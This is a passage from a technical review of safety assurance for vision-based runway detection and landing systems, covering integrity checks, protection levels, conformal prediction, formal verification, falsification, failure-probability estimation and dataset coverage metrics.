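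Valentin and colleagues apply it to runway corners in their 2025 paper. After solving for the pose, the software projects the surveyed corners back into the image and compares them with the network's corners. It divides each difference by its stated standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. If the network's errors follow their stated distributions, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each spare measurement. Four corners leave two spare measurements, so the probability that the sum exceeds t is e^(−t/2), and a threshold of 23 gives about one false alarm in 100,000 images. The printed algorithm reverses the comparison and would reject ordinary images, but the text describes it correctly.

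In one of Valentin and colleagues' images, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No possible pose fits both that position and the correct near corners. To test the check more widely, they added the same 184-metre error to the predictions for every validation image. The resulting sums were clearly separate from those for the unaltered predictions. However, the test covers only one kind and size of error.

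Valentin and colleagues also point out that the check fails if all the corners are wrong together. For example, if the network finds a parallel runway with the same dimensions as the intended one, the four corners fit perfectly, but the calculated pose is off by the distance between the runways.

#### Bounding the error that remains

A measurement can pass the check and still be wrong, because a fault may be too small to notice or may look like a change of pose. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* therefore calculates a protection level, a bound that the pose error should exceed only with a specified small probability, even if the check has missed a fault. The crew or autopilot may use the system as long as the protection level is below the largest error the operation can tolerate.

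The bound is the sum of two parts. The first covers ordinary noise and is about 4.6 standard deviations at the paper's settings. The second covers a fault in one corner. To compute this second part, the algorithm looks for the direction in which moving a corner would change the pose most while increasing the mismatch least. It then looks for the largest such fault that the check might still miss.

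The paper simulates a 50-metre-wide runway and a camera with a focal length of about 7,350 pixels, which resolves far finer detail than the camera in the earlier example. At 2 kilometres on a 3-degree path, a one-pixel error in the runway's width would change the estimated distance by only 11 metres. Yet the protection level for distance is over 700 metres, because it must allow for an undetected fault as well as noise. The protection levels for height and sideways position are between 24 and 52 metres.

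If another instrument supplies the attitude, the level for distance falls below 140 metres, and those for sideways position and height fall to about 2.5 and 6 metres. This could decide whether a system can confirm that the aircraft is inside its ODD. For an aircraft 2,000 metres before the threshold, on a 3-degree path to a point 305 metres past it, the worst combination of errors within these bounds puts the vertical path angle between 2.7 and 3.4 degrees, well inside Cappi and colleagues' range of 2.2 to 3.8. Without the supplied attitude, even a height bound of 24 metres leaves a range from 1.8 to 5.2 degrees. This calculation is pessimistic because the distance and height errors are partly correlated, but it shows how much the inertial sensor contributes.

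The paper treats the supplied attitude as exact, which is a strong assumption for such a high-resolution camera. An error of 0.1 degrees, from the instrument or from a slight misalignment between it and the camera, would move the runway by about 13 pixels.

Additional keypoints also lower the bound. With the camera one kilometre from the threshold, the protection level for distance falls from over 400 metres with four keypoints to below 26 metres with 30. Averaging alone would reduce it only to about 150 metres, so most of the improvement comes from more spare measurements to detect a fault. The simulated camera is 150 metres up at that point, on a path of more than 8 degrees. This steeper view probably makes distance easier to judge than on a normal approach.

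For these bounds, the paper assumes that each keypoint is faulty in one image out of 10,000, independently of the others, because there are no failure records for keypoints like those for satellites. It also accepts a one in 100,000 risk that the bound fails. Thys and colleagues calculate that a navigation system for precision approaches may give dangerously wrong information at most 3.5 times in 10 million approaches. Meeting that limit would require larger protection levels or better measurements.

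### Margins from conformal prediction

In conformal prediction, a developer runs a trained model on a set of calibration images, measures its errors and chooses a margin that would have been large enough for, say, 90% of the images. The same margin should then be large enough in at least 90% of new cases if they come from the same conditions. The method does not assume any particular distribution of errors.

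*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to the box that a detector draws around the runway. The box should contain the whole runway, because the software discards everything outside it before looking for corners. The usual performance measures hardly test for this. The paper's two detectors had mean average precisions of 97% and 98%, but their scores fell to about 1% when a detection counted only if the box contained the entire runway.

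They then enlarged the boxes, aiming to contain the runway in at least 70% of cases. They allowed each of the four sides to fail in 7.5% of cases, which keeps the total at most 30% even if no two sides fail in the same case. The enlarged boxes contained the runway in 74% to 77% of cases. Each side moved outwards by 7 to 12 pixels on average, depending on the detector and on whether the margin was a fixed number of pixels or a share of the box's size. The stricter precision score rose to between 53% and 57%.

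A box that cuts off part of the runway a quarter of the time is far too unreliable for landing. A higher success rate requires larger boxes and many more calibration images. For a failure rate of one in 100,000, this method would need about 400,000 images, whereas Zouzou and colleagues' whole test set has 2,315. Daedalean's simpler solution, tripling the size of every box, probably avoids most cut-off runways, but it has no statistical guarantee and leaves fewer pixels for the runway.

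The guarantee is also an average over all conditions, so a margin could fail often at long range and still meet the overall target by almost always succeeding at short range. The guarantee applies to the box, so it does not bound the error in the pose that the later stages calculate.

### When the network supplies its own parameters

A system needs the aircraft's parameters to determine whether the aircraft is inside the ODD. If those parameters come from the same network the ODD was defined for, the check is circular, because an error by the network can hide the fact that the aircraft has left the domain. Suppose the domain ends at 6,000 metres from the runway and the aircraft is 7,000 metres away. The near end of the 45-metre-wide runway is 5.7 pixels wide in the example camera's image. If the network overestimates that width by one pixel, the calculated distance is 5,960 metres, and the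 aircraft appears to be inside the domain. Similarly, an aircraft lined up with the wrong parallel runway would appear to have a lateral path angle of zero.

Calibrated uncertainty does not remove the circularity. As Valentin and colleagues acknowledge, a network's stated uncertainties can be expected to be reliable only on data to which it generalises well, and elsewhere it may be confidently wrong. One would therefore have to know that an image is suitable before trusting the network's evidence that it is. Conformal prediction has the same limitation because its guarantee requires new images to resemble the calibration images. The RAIM-style check does somewhat better because it also uses the surveyed shape of the runway, which does not come from the network, but it accepts any error consistent with that shape.

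The same problem can affect the development data. If a team used its own network to label recorded flights with distances and angles, the network could give images from outside the domain values that fall inside it, and these errors would become part of the evidence about the domain's coverage. Acubed avoids this by labelling images with the aircraft's own navigation data.

### Independent sources and their limits

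An aircraft has several other ways of measuring its parameters. None of them covers the whole ODD.

| Source | What it provides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver with correction signals | Position, and thus distance and both path angles if the runway's coordinates are correct | Jamming, false signals and outages |
| Inertial unit | Attitude, and changes in position over a short time | Its position drifts, and the camera may not be perfectly aligned with it |
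| Barometric altimeter | Altitude, calculated from air pressure | Depends on the correct local pressure setting |
| Radio altimeter | Height above the ground directly below | The ground before the runway may be higher or lower than the runway |
| Clock, combined with position | Height and direction of the sun | No information about cloud or haze |

An altitude error matters more as the aircraft nears the runway. Near sea level, a pressure setting that is wrong by one hectopascal shifts the barometric altitude by about 8 metres. This changes the vertical path angle by less than 0.1 degrees at 6,000 metres before the threshold, but by about 0.8 degrees at 280 metres. A radio altimeter works better at 280 metres because the ground below is usually close to runway level. Several kilometres out, the aircraft may be crossing a valley, and the radio altimeter would need a terrain map to give the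 height above the runway. Interference in its frequency band can also disturb it.

Satellite positioning is the most useful comparison because it can supply all three position parameters without a camera, and it would immediately expose a confusion between parallel runways 300 metres apart. Thys and colleagues' design runs two navigation solutions in parallel, one using satellites and the other using the camera. Combining both sources in a single filter would also keep guidance going through a satellite outage, but the camera's possible faults would use up part of the permitted risk, and the satellite service would have to meet a stricter limit. With separate solutions, the camera serves as a backup, and the design can permit loss of the satellite signal in one approach out of 1,000, 12.5 times as often as without the camera.

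Keeping the satellite and camera solutions separate also makes it possible to compare them while both are working. Once the satellite service fails, the camera loses its best independent check just when the aircraft starts to depend on it. If the satellite signals are false, a disagreement shows that one of the solutions is wrong but not which one.

The inertial unit can bridge part of the gap by carrying the last trusted position forward. A navigation-grade unit may drift by about a nautical mile in an hour, or very roughly 80 metres over the 150 seconds that Thys and colleagues give as the typical length of a precision approach. That accuracy is enough to detect that the camera has picked the wrong runway, but not to confirm a lateral path angle close to the threshold. Thys and colleagues' two solutions also share an inertial unit and a barometric altimeter, so a fault in either instrument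 could affect both solutions in the same way.

Adding cameras provides less independence than adding other kinds of sensor. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hypothetical system that uses one camera on the nose and one on each wing to estimate an aircraft's sideways distance and heading relative to the runway centreline after touchdown. This arrangement can cope with a dirty lens or a broken sensor, but heavy rain or a worn centreline would affect all three views. If the cameras' networks were trained on the same images, they might also make the same mistakes.

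## Why safety claims are verified over parameters instead of pixels

A developer has to show that the pose estimate is accurate enough everywhere in the ODD, but tests on sample images leave gaps. A network that works at path angles of 3.0 and 3.1 degrees might fail at 3.05. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) cites DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, for the principle that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors. Formal verification tries to fill the gaps with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a set. The developer first has to define that set as a region of either the parameter space or pixel values.

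### The claim over the domain

Let f be the perception software, which turns an image into an estimated pose, and let g(p, e) again be the image at pose p, with e for everything else. D is the set of poses in the ODD, and E is the set of other conditions it permits. The claim is then:

for every p in D and every e in E, ‖f(g(p, e)) − p‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for the size of the error. Metres and degrees cannot be added directly, so a developer has to weight them or set a separate bound ε for each parameter. For example, one bound might require the estimated vertical path angle to be within 0.2 degrees of the true angle for every pose in the approach cone, in clear daylight.

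In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) pursue almost exactly this goal, but without e. They assume the ideal image depends only on the camera, its pose and the known shape of the object in view.

Some researchers instead analyze the whole flight, including the controller, to prove that every trajectory from a set of starting states stays within limits. This closed-loop claim can hold even if a few estimates are poor, because later ones may correct the course. It can also fail when every estimate is fairly good, if small errors keep pushing the aircraft in the same direction.

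### How pixel robustness differs

Pixel robustness concerns small changes around a given image x₀:

for every image x whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most r, ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ ε.

Local robustness needs no model of the scene and is a reasonable way to describe sensor noise. Katz and colleagues report that verification researchers have mostly studied this kind of property. However, it does not show whether f(x₀), the output for the original image, was right. A network that outputs 3.0 degrees for every image is perfectly robust, but it is wrong by 0.8 degrees at the edge of the approach cone.

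A network that is accurate at x₀ and robust around it may still fail at a slightly different pose. When the example camera is 6,000 metres from the threshold, the runway covers about 90 pixels. Turning the camera by 0.1 degrees shifts the runway sideways by 1.5 pixels, so about 50 pixels change between grass and runway. If grass has a brightness of 80 and the runway 160, on a scale from 0 to 255, each of those pixels changes by 80. A robustness proof for changes of up to 5 per pixel would not cover the new image.

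Raising r to 80 would add the shifted runway to the set, but also an image in which every runway pixel has the colour of grass. No network can find the runway in that image, so the robustness claim would be false for any useful detector.

The domain claim covers only images that g can produce, so it does not imply pixel robustness either. There are about 10³⁰⁸ possible greyscale images of just 8 by 16 pixels, and nearly all of them look like static. A network could be accurate on every landing scene and still change its output when someone adds a faint, specially designed pattern to one. If a developer expects such patterns, from an attacker or a faulty sensor, E has to include them.

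Working with pixels also makes the proof much larger. Katz and colleagues divide the two state variables of a taxiing aircraft into 128 intervals each, which gives 16,384 cells to check. Their network's input has 128 pixels, and splitting each pixel's range into two intervals would give about 3 × 10³⁸ cells. They add that one would first have to define the set of all pixel arrays that look like a runway.

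### From 17 tests to a whole range

An example with one parameter shows how a proof can cover untested poses. A developer wants to bound the error in the vertical path angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, with everything else fixed. Testing every 0.1 degrees takes 17 images. Suppose the largest error among them is 0.10 degrees.

Every angle in the range is within 0.05 degrees of a tested one. If the error changes by at most 0.5 degrees per degree of path angle, it can grow by at most 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 degrees between a tested angle and an untested one. The error is therefore at most 0.125 degrees over the whole range, which contains infinitely many angles.

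The proof depends on the rate limit of 0.5, called a Lipschitz constant. The developer has to derive this limit by analyzing the network and how the image changes with the angle. The 17 results aren't enough, because the error could be small at 3.0 and 3.1 degrees but spike between them. Santa Cruz and Shoukry note that computing exactly how much a network's output can vary within a region is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large network. Existing tools calculate upper limits instead, which are often far too high.

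Multiplying the largest amplification of each layer gives a simple upper limit on the network's amplification. For ten layers that can each double a change, the limit is 1,024, even if no real image triggers all ten doublings. With a rate limit of 1,024 instead of 0.5, the developer would need 32,769 images instead of 17 for the same guarantee.

The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of parameters. Seventeen values for each of the six pose parameters make about 24 million combinations, which would take under three days to test at 100 images a second. Adding four more parameters with 17 values each, such as the sun's height and direction, haze and runway width, would extend this to about 640 years.

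Santa Cruz and colleagues turn the grid argument into a theorem for all six pose parameters. Their bound on the error is

(δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε₀.

Here ε₀ is the largest error on the grid and η is the greatest distance from any pose to the nearest grid point. L₁ limits how fast the image changes with the pose, and L₂ limits how fast the estimate changes with the image. δ is the largest distance between two poses that no estimator could tell apart because they give the same image. Some objects make δ very large. A plain rectangle, for example, looks the same from both ends, so the developer would have to exclude one of the two directions.

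The theorem gives a looser bound than the one-parameter example. An accurate estimate has to change by about one degree when the true angle does, so L₁L₂ is at least about 1 and the factor in the second bracket is at least about 2. The theorem therefore allows the error to grow by 0.1 degrees between the 17 test points, instead of 0.025, even with the best possible network and a δ of zero.

L₁ is also a problem because the images in this work are black and white. A pixel flips from 0 to 1 at a single pose, so L₁ is infinite unless the camera model produces the same image at every pose. The theorem therefore needs a smoothed camera model or an extra allowance for these jumps. Greyscale pixels change more gradually because each one averages the light over its area.

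### Writing the camera as a network

Verification tools work on neural networks, so one way to include the camera in a proof is to write it as a network too. Santa Cruz and Shoukry did this in 2022 with NNLander-VeriF, in which a network steers the aircraft directly from the image:

1. They describe the aircraft's state by the pixel positions of the ends of the runway's edges instead of by metres and degrees. This moves the division by depth out of the camera model, and verification tools handle what is left more easily.
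2. For each pixel, they check whether a runway edge crosses one of its four sides. This takes only sums and comparisons, which a network with hand-set weights can perform exactly.
3. They connect this camera network to the steering network, which gives a single network from the aircraft's state to the steering command.
4. They divide the states into regions and work out how much the command may vary within each before the aircraft could reach an unsafe state. A verification tool then checks that the network stays within that limit.

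The method is sound but not complete, meaning that it never classifies an unsafe system as safe but may fail to prove that a safe system is safe. In the example, the images had 16 by 16 pixels, the aircraft flew at a constant 25 metres per second and the steering network had two layers of 128 neurons. Checking each region took 76 seconds on average, so checking all 4,096 would take about three and a half days.

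The property was also easy to satisfy. The aircraft had to avoid being 200 metres up with a pitch of 1 radian (57 degrees), which is a much weaker requirement than landing accurately. The camera network needs 68 neurons per pixel for each runway edge, or 17,408 neurons at 16 by 16 pixels and 71 million at the 1024 by 1024 pixels of *LARD 2.0*.

The 2026 framework of Santa Cruz and colleagues removes several of these restrictions. Its camera model handles yaw and roll as well as pitch, and draws filled shapes instead of lines. The model's weights still come from the camera's specifications and the object's dimensions, so it needs no training. The pose estimator is trained on the images the camera model produces, and only the estimator has to run in the vehicle.

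The framework also allows a limited number of wrong pixels anywhere in the image, and a separate stage removes other objects from the scene. The guarantee doesn't cover large obstructions or overall changes in light. In an experiment with real images, the pose errors stayed within the calculated bound. However, the object was a traffic sign rather than a runway in haze, and the images came from an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of complete pictures.

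*Perception with Guarantees* (2026) also seeks certified pose estimates. It uses reachability analysis, which calculates a set containing every output a system can produce from a given set of inputs. All such exact approaches require an engineer to write down g, which is realistic for the outline of a runway but much less so for its surface and surroundings.

### Learning the camera model from images

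Katz and colleagues trained their generator network to produce taxiing images so that they would not have to define g by hand. They connected its output to the input of the network that estimates the aircraft's position and heading. The combined network takes the two state variables and the generator's two extra numbers, called latent variables, so it has four inputs instead of 128.

For each of the 16,384 cells, a verification tool calculated the smallest and largest steering angles the system could command across all latent values. The equations of motion then gave every cell the aircraft could reach next. Because these results may include cells the aircraft cannot actually reach, an apparent path off the runway is inconclusive, but a cell with no such path is safe.

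The proof covered every starting position on the runway as long as the heading error was fairly small. The inconclusive cells were near the edges with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no room to turn. From any start within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of its direction, the aircraft reached a small area around the centre within 16 seconds and stayed there.

This 2021 result depended on heavy simplification. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the original colour images had 200 by 360 pixels, and the generator used in the proof was a smaller network trained to imitate a better one. After seeing their first results, Katz and colleagues also cut each latent variable's range from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced unnatural images near the limits. This removed 36% of the latent space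 from the proof.

To check that the generator still covered enough, they searched for the closest image it could produce to each training image, with a distance of 1 corresponding to one pixel changing from white to black. The check showed that one version of the generator, which was rejected, had stopped drawing the dashes of the centreline. But it used the simulated images the generator was trained on, so it could not reveal anything missing from them.

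#### A newer camera model with physical inputs

The latent variables in that work have no direct physical meaning. A range of ±0.8 doesn't correspond to any amount of sunlight or haze, so a developer can't compare it with an ODD. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces them with physical quantities such as lighting, each with its own range. The set of conditions the proof covers then has the same form as the environmental part of an ODD.

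Akinwande and colleagues' renderer is also more accurate than Katz and colleagues' generator. Its typical pixel error on taxiing images kept out of training was 21% lower, with almost the same number of parameters. Akinwande and colleagues did not repeat the taxiing proof with it. They ran their verification procedure on a car that has to brake for an obstacle, using simulated images of 32 by 32 pixels and dividing the car's possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

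| Camera model | Verification method | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale generator | Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour renderer with physical inputs | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Much of the improvement over the earlier method, from *Scalable Surrogate Verification*, came from working backwards. As well as following the car forwards until the calculated range of positions becomes too wide, the procedure calculates which states could lead to a collision and shows that the car is never in one of them. This backward step decided 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells. For the colour renderer, the procedure had not yet reached 1,822 of the undecided cells, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would take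 about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

Most of the 35% of the state space found unsafe reflects the benchmark's limited braking force rather than the camera. In about 32% of the state space, even full braking could not stop the car in time.

The colour result also required a simpler perception network, because the benchmark's original network uses attention, a common component of modern networks that verification tools handle poorly. Given 10 GPU-hours, the procedure verified 120 cells with the simpler network but only 10 with the original. However, the original network estimates distance more than twice as accurately.

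### Verifying the corners instead of the pose

When a system uses ordinary geometry to calculate the aircraft's pose from the runway's corners, a proof only needs to show that each estimated corner is within a certain number of pixels of its true position. An engineer can then calculate the largest possible pose error.

Doing this for each corner separately gives poor bounds. Suppose each corner may be off by one pixel. At 6,000 metres, the near end of the example runway is 6.65 pixels wide. If its two corners move apart by a pixel each, the distance estimated from the width falls to about 4,600 metres. If they move towards each other, it rises to 8,600 metres. If both move the same way, the width doesn't change. A limit on how far the corners may move relative to each other would exclude only the harmful combinations.

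*From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) studies how to verify keypoint detection with such joint specifications. It follows *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024), which Boeing supported. Both titles describe the property as robustness. Like a robustness proof for whole poses, one for corners covers changes to given images, so it extends to the approach cone only if those changes include the ones caused by the aircraft's motion.

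Earlier work also applied formal verification to aircraft networks. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) cites a 2021 analysis by Kouvaros and colleagues and a verification tool called VENUS. Such tools repeatedly split the inputs into smaller sets until they can decide whether the property holds for each one, and they produce a counterexample when it fails. Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked for the autonomous-flight company Xwing, considered these tools too slow for the networks the industry uses.

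### Contracts between perception and control

Li and colleagues, from Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois, split the closed-loop problem in two using a perception contract, which limits the estimation error allowed in each state and environment. They prove that the aircraft lands safely if the contract holds, and separately check whether the perception software satisfies it.

The first part needs no images. Suppose the contract limits the error in the estimated vertical path angle to 0.2 degrees, and the controller steers down whenever the estimate is above 3.0 degrees and up whenever it is below. If the true angle is above 3.2 or below 2.8 degrees, the estimate is on the same side of 3.0, so the controller steers in the right direction. An aircraft that starts between 2.8 and 3.2 degrees can leave this band only by as much as it drifts before a correction takes effect. If that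 drift is at most 0.1 degrees, the angle stays between 2.7 and 3.3 degrees, well inside the approach cone.

The second part needs the image function again, to check the error limit of 0.2 degrees. Developers usually check it by sampling images, so Santa Cruz and colleagues object that perception contracts give only probabilistic guarantees and that these do not combine into a guarantee for a larger system. The division is still useful, because a developer who retrains the network has to repeat only the second part. If the contract fails in some conditions, such as a low sun, the developer can remove those conditions from the domain and repeat the proof for the rest.

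*A Framework for Testing and Verification of Vision-Based Automated Landing* (Jia, 2023), a thesis from the same university, describes a simulation built to explore such conditions. In it, a neural network estimates the aircraft's pose, and the navigation and control software uses this estimate to fly the aircraft. Simulating complete landings can help identify where the system operates safely.

### Searching a simulator for failures

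Falsification looks for a counterexample instead of a proof. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues applied it to a simulated Beechcraft Baron 58 landing at Ann Arbor, Michigan. The landing system finds the runway with a YOLO detector and locates the runway's corners by comparing the image with a stack of reference images. It then calculates the aircraft's pose from the corners and passes it to a conventional controller.

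Five requirements for the last 800 metres of the approach limit the aircraft's speed in three directions, its sideways deviation and its height. A program called Breach searched for disturbances that would violate one. With perfect position data, the aircraft tolerated errors of up to 6.5 metres sideways, 2.5 degrees in yaw and 15% in distance. The vision system's average errors were much smaller, at 0.3 metres sideways, 0.04 degrees in yaw and 4.4 metres in distance. Landings that began on the glide path met all five requirements.

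The aircraft also started the approach from a 21-by-21 grid of positions up to 10 metres off the glide path. With perfect position data, it coped with starts from 6 metres on one side to 7 on the other, and from 9 metres below to 8 above. With vision, these ranges shrank to 4 and 6 metres sideways, and 7 metres below and 6 above, about 40% less area. Successes and failures were also mixed together near the boundary. Most of the failures with vision happened when the aircraft swung so far that the runway left the image.

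A failure found in such a search is informative, but finding none is only weak evidence of safety. Breach disturbed one quantity at a time and tried only five samples for each limit, so it could easily have missed a harmful combination of errors. The simulation also had no wind, and the reference images came from the same simulated runway as the test images, which made matching them easier than it would be in flight.

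The reliability of a proof or a search also depends on the requirement it uses, and the requirements turned out to be uncertain. When Shoouri and colleagues compared them with recordings of two real flights, both flights broke the limit on forward speed. The researchers suspect that noisy measurements were the cause, and they acknowledge that the limits are rough estimates.

### Estimating the probability of failure

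Durand and colleagues treat the network as a closed box and estimate how often it fails. They sample the operational domain, with parameters such as distance and weather, rather than the sensor space of pixel colours and brightness. Their safety analysis allowed the runway detector to fail with a probability of at most one in 10,000 per approach.

With random testing, a developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting the limit. Durand and colleagues therefore use Bayesian safety validation, which fits a model of where failures occur and chooses each new test where it should be most informative. Weighting the fitted model's predictions by how likely each condition is gives the failure probability.

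The demonstration uses two parameters. The glide-slope angle follows a normal distribution around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.3, cut off at 1 and 7 degrees. The distance runs from 0 to 4 nautical miles, with shorter distances more likely. The demonstration stopped after 33 iterations with an estimated failure probability of 0.0058, 58 times the limit.

They stopped early on purpose to show what a developer could do next. The developer could improve the model in the regions where it fails, or use the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the requirement. For that to be true, the roughly 18% of cases beyond that distance under their assumed distribution would have to contain more than 98% of the estimated failures. The detector would then fail in about 3% of the distant cases and almost never in the closer ones.

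Such a number is reliable only if failures form regions smooth enough for the fitted model to find. A small pocket of failures between the test points would go unnoticed, just as a spike between 3.0 and 3.1 degrees would in the grid example. The number also can't be compared directly with the requirement, which is per approach, because each test uses one image from one pose and an approach contains many images. If 100 images each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of failure, about 1% of approaches would contain a failure. Real failures tend to come in runs, and tracking can bridge a brief run, so the true figure depends on parts of the system outside the test.

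In 2023, Durand and colleagues wrote that their work was supplementing the FAA certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The method works on networks too large for formal tools, but it gives the developer an estimate that depends on the assumed distribution instead of a guarantee for every pose.

### From rendered images to real ones

Parameters make the problem tractable only if the developer has some version of g. An engineer can write it as geometry, train it on images or take it from a flight simulator, but the proof or estimate then applies only to the images that version produces. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that nothing formally connects their renderer to the camera it replaces, and they trained and tested the renderer on simulated images.

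Suppose a proof bounds the error on rendered images by ε. For a real image of the same pose and conditions,

error on the real image ≤ ε + ‖f(real image) − f(rendered image)‖.

The last term is the change in the network's output when a real image replaces the rendered one. To bound it, a developer still needs a form of pixel robustness. Santa Cruz and colleagues include such a term in their theorem, which adds L₂√n to the bound if n pixels are wrong.

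This works only while the differences are small. With 100 wrong pixels, the added term is ten times L₂, so to keep it below 0.1 degrees, the network's output can change by at most 0.01 degrees when one pixel flips. At 6,000 metres, the example runway covers only about 90 pixels, so 100 wrong pixels could erase it. A shadow or a patch of different-coloured grass could easily alter more than 100 pixels, even if it had no effect on a good detector.

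Comparing the network's outputs on matching real and rendered images is therefore more useful than comparing the pixels. Katz and colleagues made a similar comparison between simulator images and their generator's images, and found that the network's errors had a similar spread on both. To compare the simulator with reality, Durand and colleagues suggest flying the test points their method selects and checking whether the real detector fails where the simulated one did. Between those points, the developer would again need a limit on how fast the error can change.

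## Measuring how much of the domain has been covered

Developers can't yet prove that a large perception network works at every pose in its domain, so most of their evidence comes from a limited set of test images. EASA wants those images to cover the whole ODD. To measure coverage, a developer can divide each parameter's range into intervals, called bins. A cell is a combination of one bin from each parameter, and the simplest measure of coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one image.

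### Completeness and representativeness

Cappi and colleagues distinguish a dataset's completeness from its representativeness. A dataset is complete to the extent that it covers the ODD according to stated criteria. It is representative if it covers the full range of every parameter and each parameter's values follow the specified distribution.

Suppose an ODD has only two parameters. The vertical path angle can be low, normal or high, and the nose can point left, straight ahead or right, giving nine combinations, or cells. According to the specification, each parameter has its middle value in 80% of approaches and each outer value in 10%, and the two parameters are independent. Three teams collect 900 images each.

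| Dataset | Images with both values in the middle (1 cell) | Images with one value in the middle (4 cells) | Images with neither in the middle (4 cells) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 720 | None | 90 low with nose left, 90 high with nose right |
| B | 100 | 100 per cell | 100 per cell |
| C | 576 | 72 per cell | 9 per cell |

Dataset A is representative because each parameter has exactly the specified distribution. But six of the nine cells are empty, so a network that fails on low approaches with the nose to the right would pass every test. Dataset B has images in every cell but isn't representative. Only 11% of its images show an ordinary approach, compared with 64% in service, so the average result on B is a poor estimate of performance on an average flight.

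Dataset C has both properties, but achieving both takes many more images as the number of parameters grows. With six parameters distributed like these two, each of the rarest cells accounts for one approach in a million, so a dataset with the same proportions would need about a million images to have one in each of those cells.

### Comparing the data with a target distribution

To measure representativeness, a developer needs a target distribution and a way to compare the data with it. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, propose the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

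D = Σ p log(p/q),

where p is a bin's share of the target distribution, q is its share of the data, and the sum runs over all bins. D is zero when the two distributions are the same. For the path angle in dataset B, p is 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and q is always one third, so D = 0.46 with natural logarithms. Stefani and colleagues rate values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure, but these are their own guidelines, not EASA's.

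The measure was tested on simulated encounters between two aircraft. The recorded altitude differences were nearly complete, filling 90% of the 100 bins, but far from representative, with a D of 1.04. Most of the records had the aircraft within 500 feet of each other in altitude, whereas the target was a broad normal distribution across 2,800 feet either way.

The result depends on whether the target is right. Stefani and colleagues advise deriving it from real operations where possible, then from representative simulations, then from physical reasoning, and last from expert opinion. Their demonstration used expert opinion and engineering assumptions. The simulations were also meant to produce near collisions, so one would expect the altitude differences to cluster around zero. The mismatch may therefore be due as much to the assumed target as to the data.

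An older approach is a pass-or-fail test. EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace tried one in ForMuLA, a project on formal methods that EASA published in 2023. Its example was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. According to Stefani and colleagues, the project compared the durations of flight phases with their target distributions, mainly using the chi-squared test. The test sometimes rejected data that looked like a good match.

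The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. If the dataset grows tenfold and the proportions stay the same, the statistic grows tenfold too, so in a very large dataset the test rejects even trivial deviations. Stefani and colleagues had 1.97 million records, and the test rejected a parameter whose distribution was almost perfectly uniform. They therefore divide the statistic by the number of records, n, and take the square root, which gives a measure called Cramér's V:

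V = √(χ²/n).

The paper's published values don't fit this formula. For the nearly uniform parameter, it reports V = 0.0013 with 100 bins. Even with all 1.97 million records, χ² would then be only about 3.3, yet the paper reports a clear rejection, which requires a χ² above about 123. The software probably also divided χ² by the number of bins minus one, which would make V about ten times too small. If so, V for the altitude data is about 1.7 instead of 0.17, and the rating changes from "good" to "fail", in line with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

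### How quickly the number of cells grows

Both measures are calculated for one parameter at a time, so they don't reveal the gaps in dataset A, which appear only in combinations of parameters. Six pose parameters with ten bins each make one million (10⁶) cells. Adding four parameters with five levels each, such as haze and runway width, multiplies this by 5⁴ = 625, to 625 million.

Creating that many images would take too long. *LARD 2.0* reports that each image source took 15 to 40 hours to generate its share of the dataset, planned at roughly 30,000 images. At those rates, generating 625 million images from one source would take 36 to 95 years.

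*LARD 2.0* planned 30 poses for each of about 980 runways, or about 29,400 in total. If every pose fell into a different cell, they would fill 2.9% of the million-cell grid. The dataset has about 110,000 images because it shows the same poses in up to five sources, so the extra images don't fill any more pose cells. The dataset reserves about half the airports for testing, so the test poses could fill only about 1.5% of the grid.

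A less demanding goal is to cover combinations of only a few parameters, such as the pairs that EASA asks for. With ten bins per parameter, each of the 15 pairs of pose parameters has 100 combinations, or 1,500 in total. Each image covers one combination from each pair, so at least 100 images are necessary, and about 1,000 random ones would probably be enough. Adding the four parameters with five levels raises the number of pair combinations to only 2,850.

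The next table shows how much of the pose space would be covered by 29,400 random poses under different criteria. The calculation assumes that the poses are spread evenly over fixed ranges, which simplifies the stepped limits in *LARD 2.0*.

| Parameters combined | Combinations to cover | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100% |
| 2 | 1,500 | 100% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 100% |
| 4 | 150,000 | 95% |
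| 5 | 600,000 | 25% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 2.9% |

The same poses could therefore support a claim of either complete or 3% coverage. A coverage figure is meaningful only if the developer also states how many parameters were combined and how wide the bins are.

### A method for reducing and counting the cells

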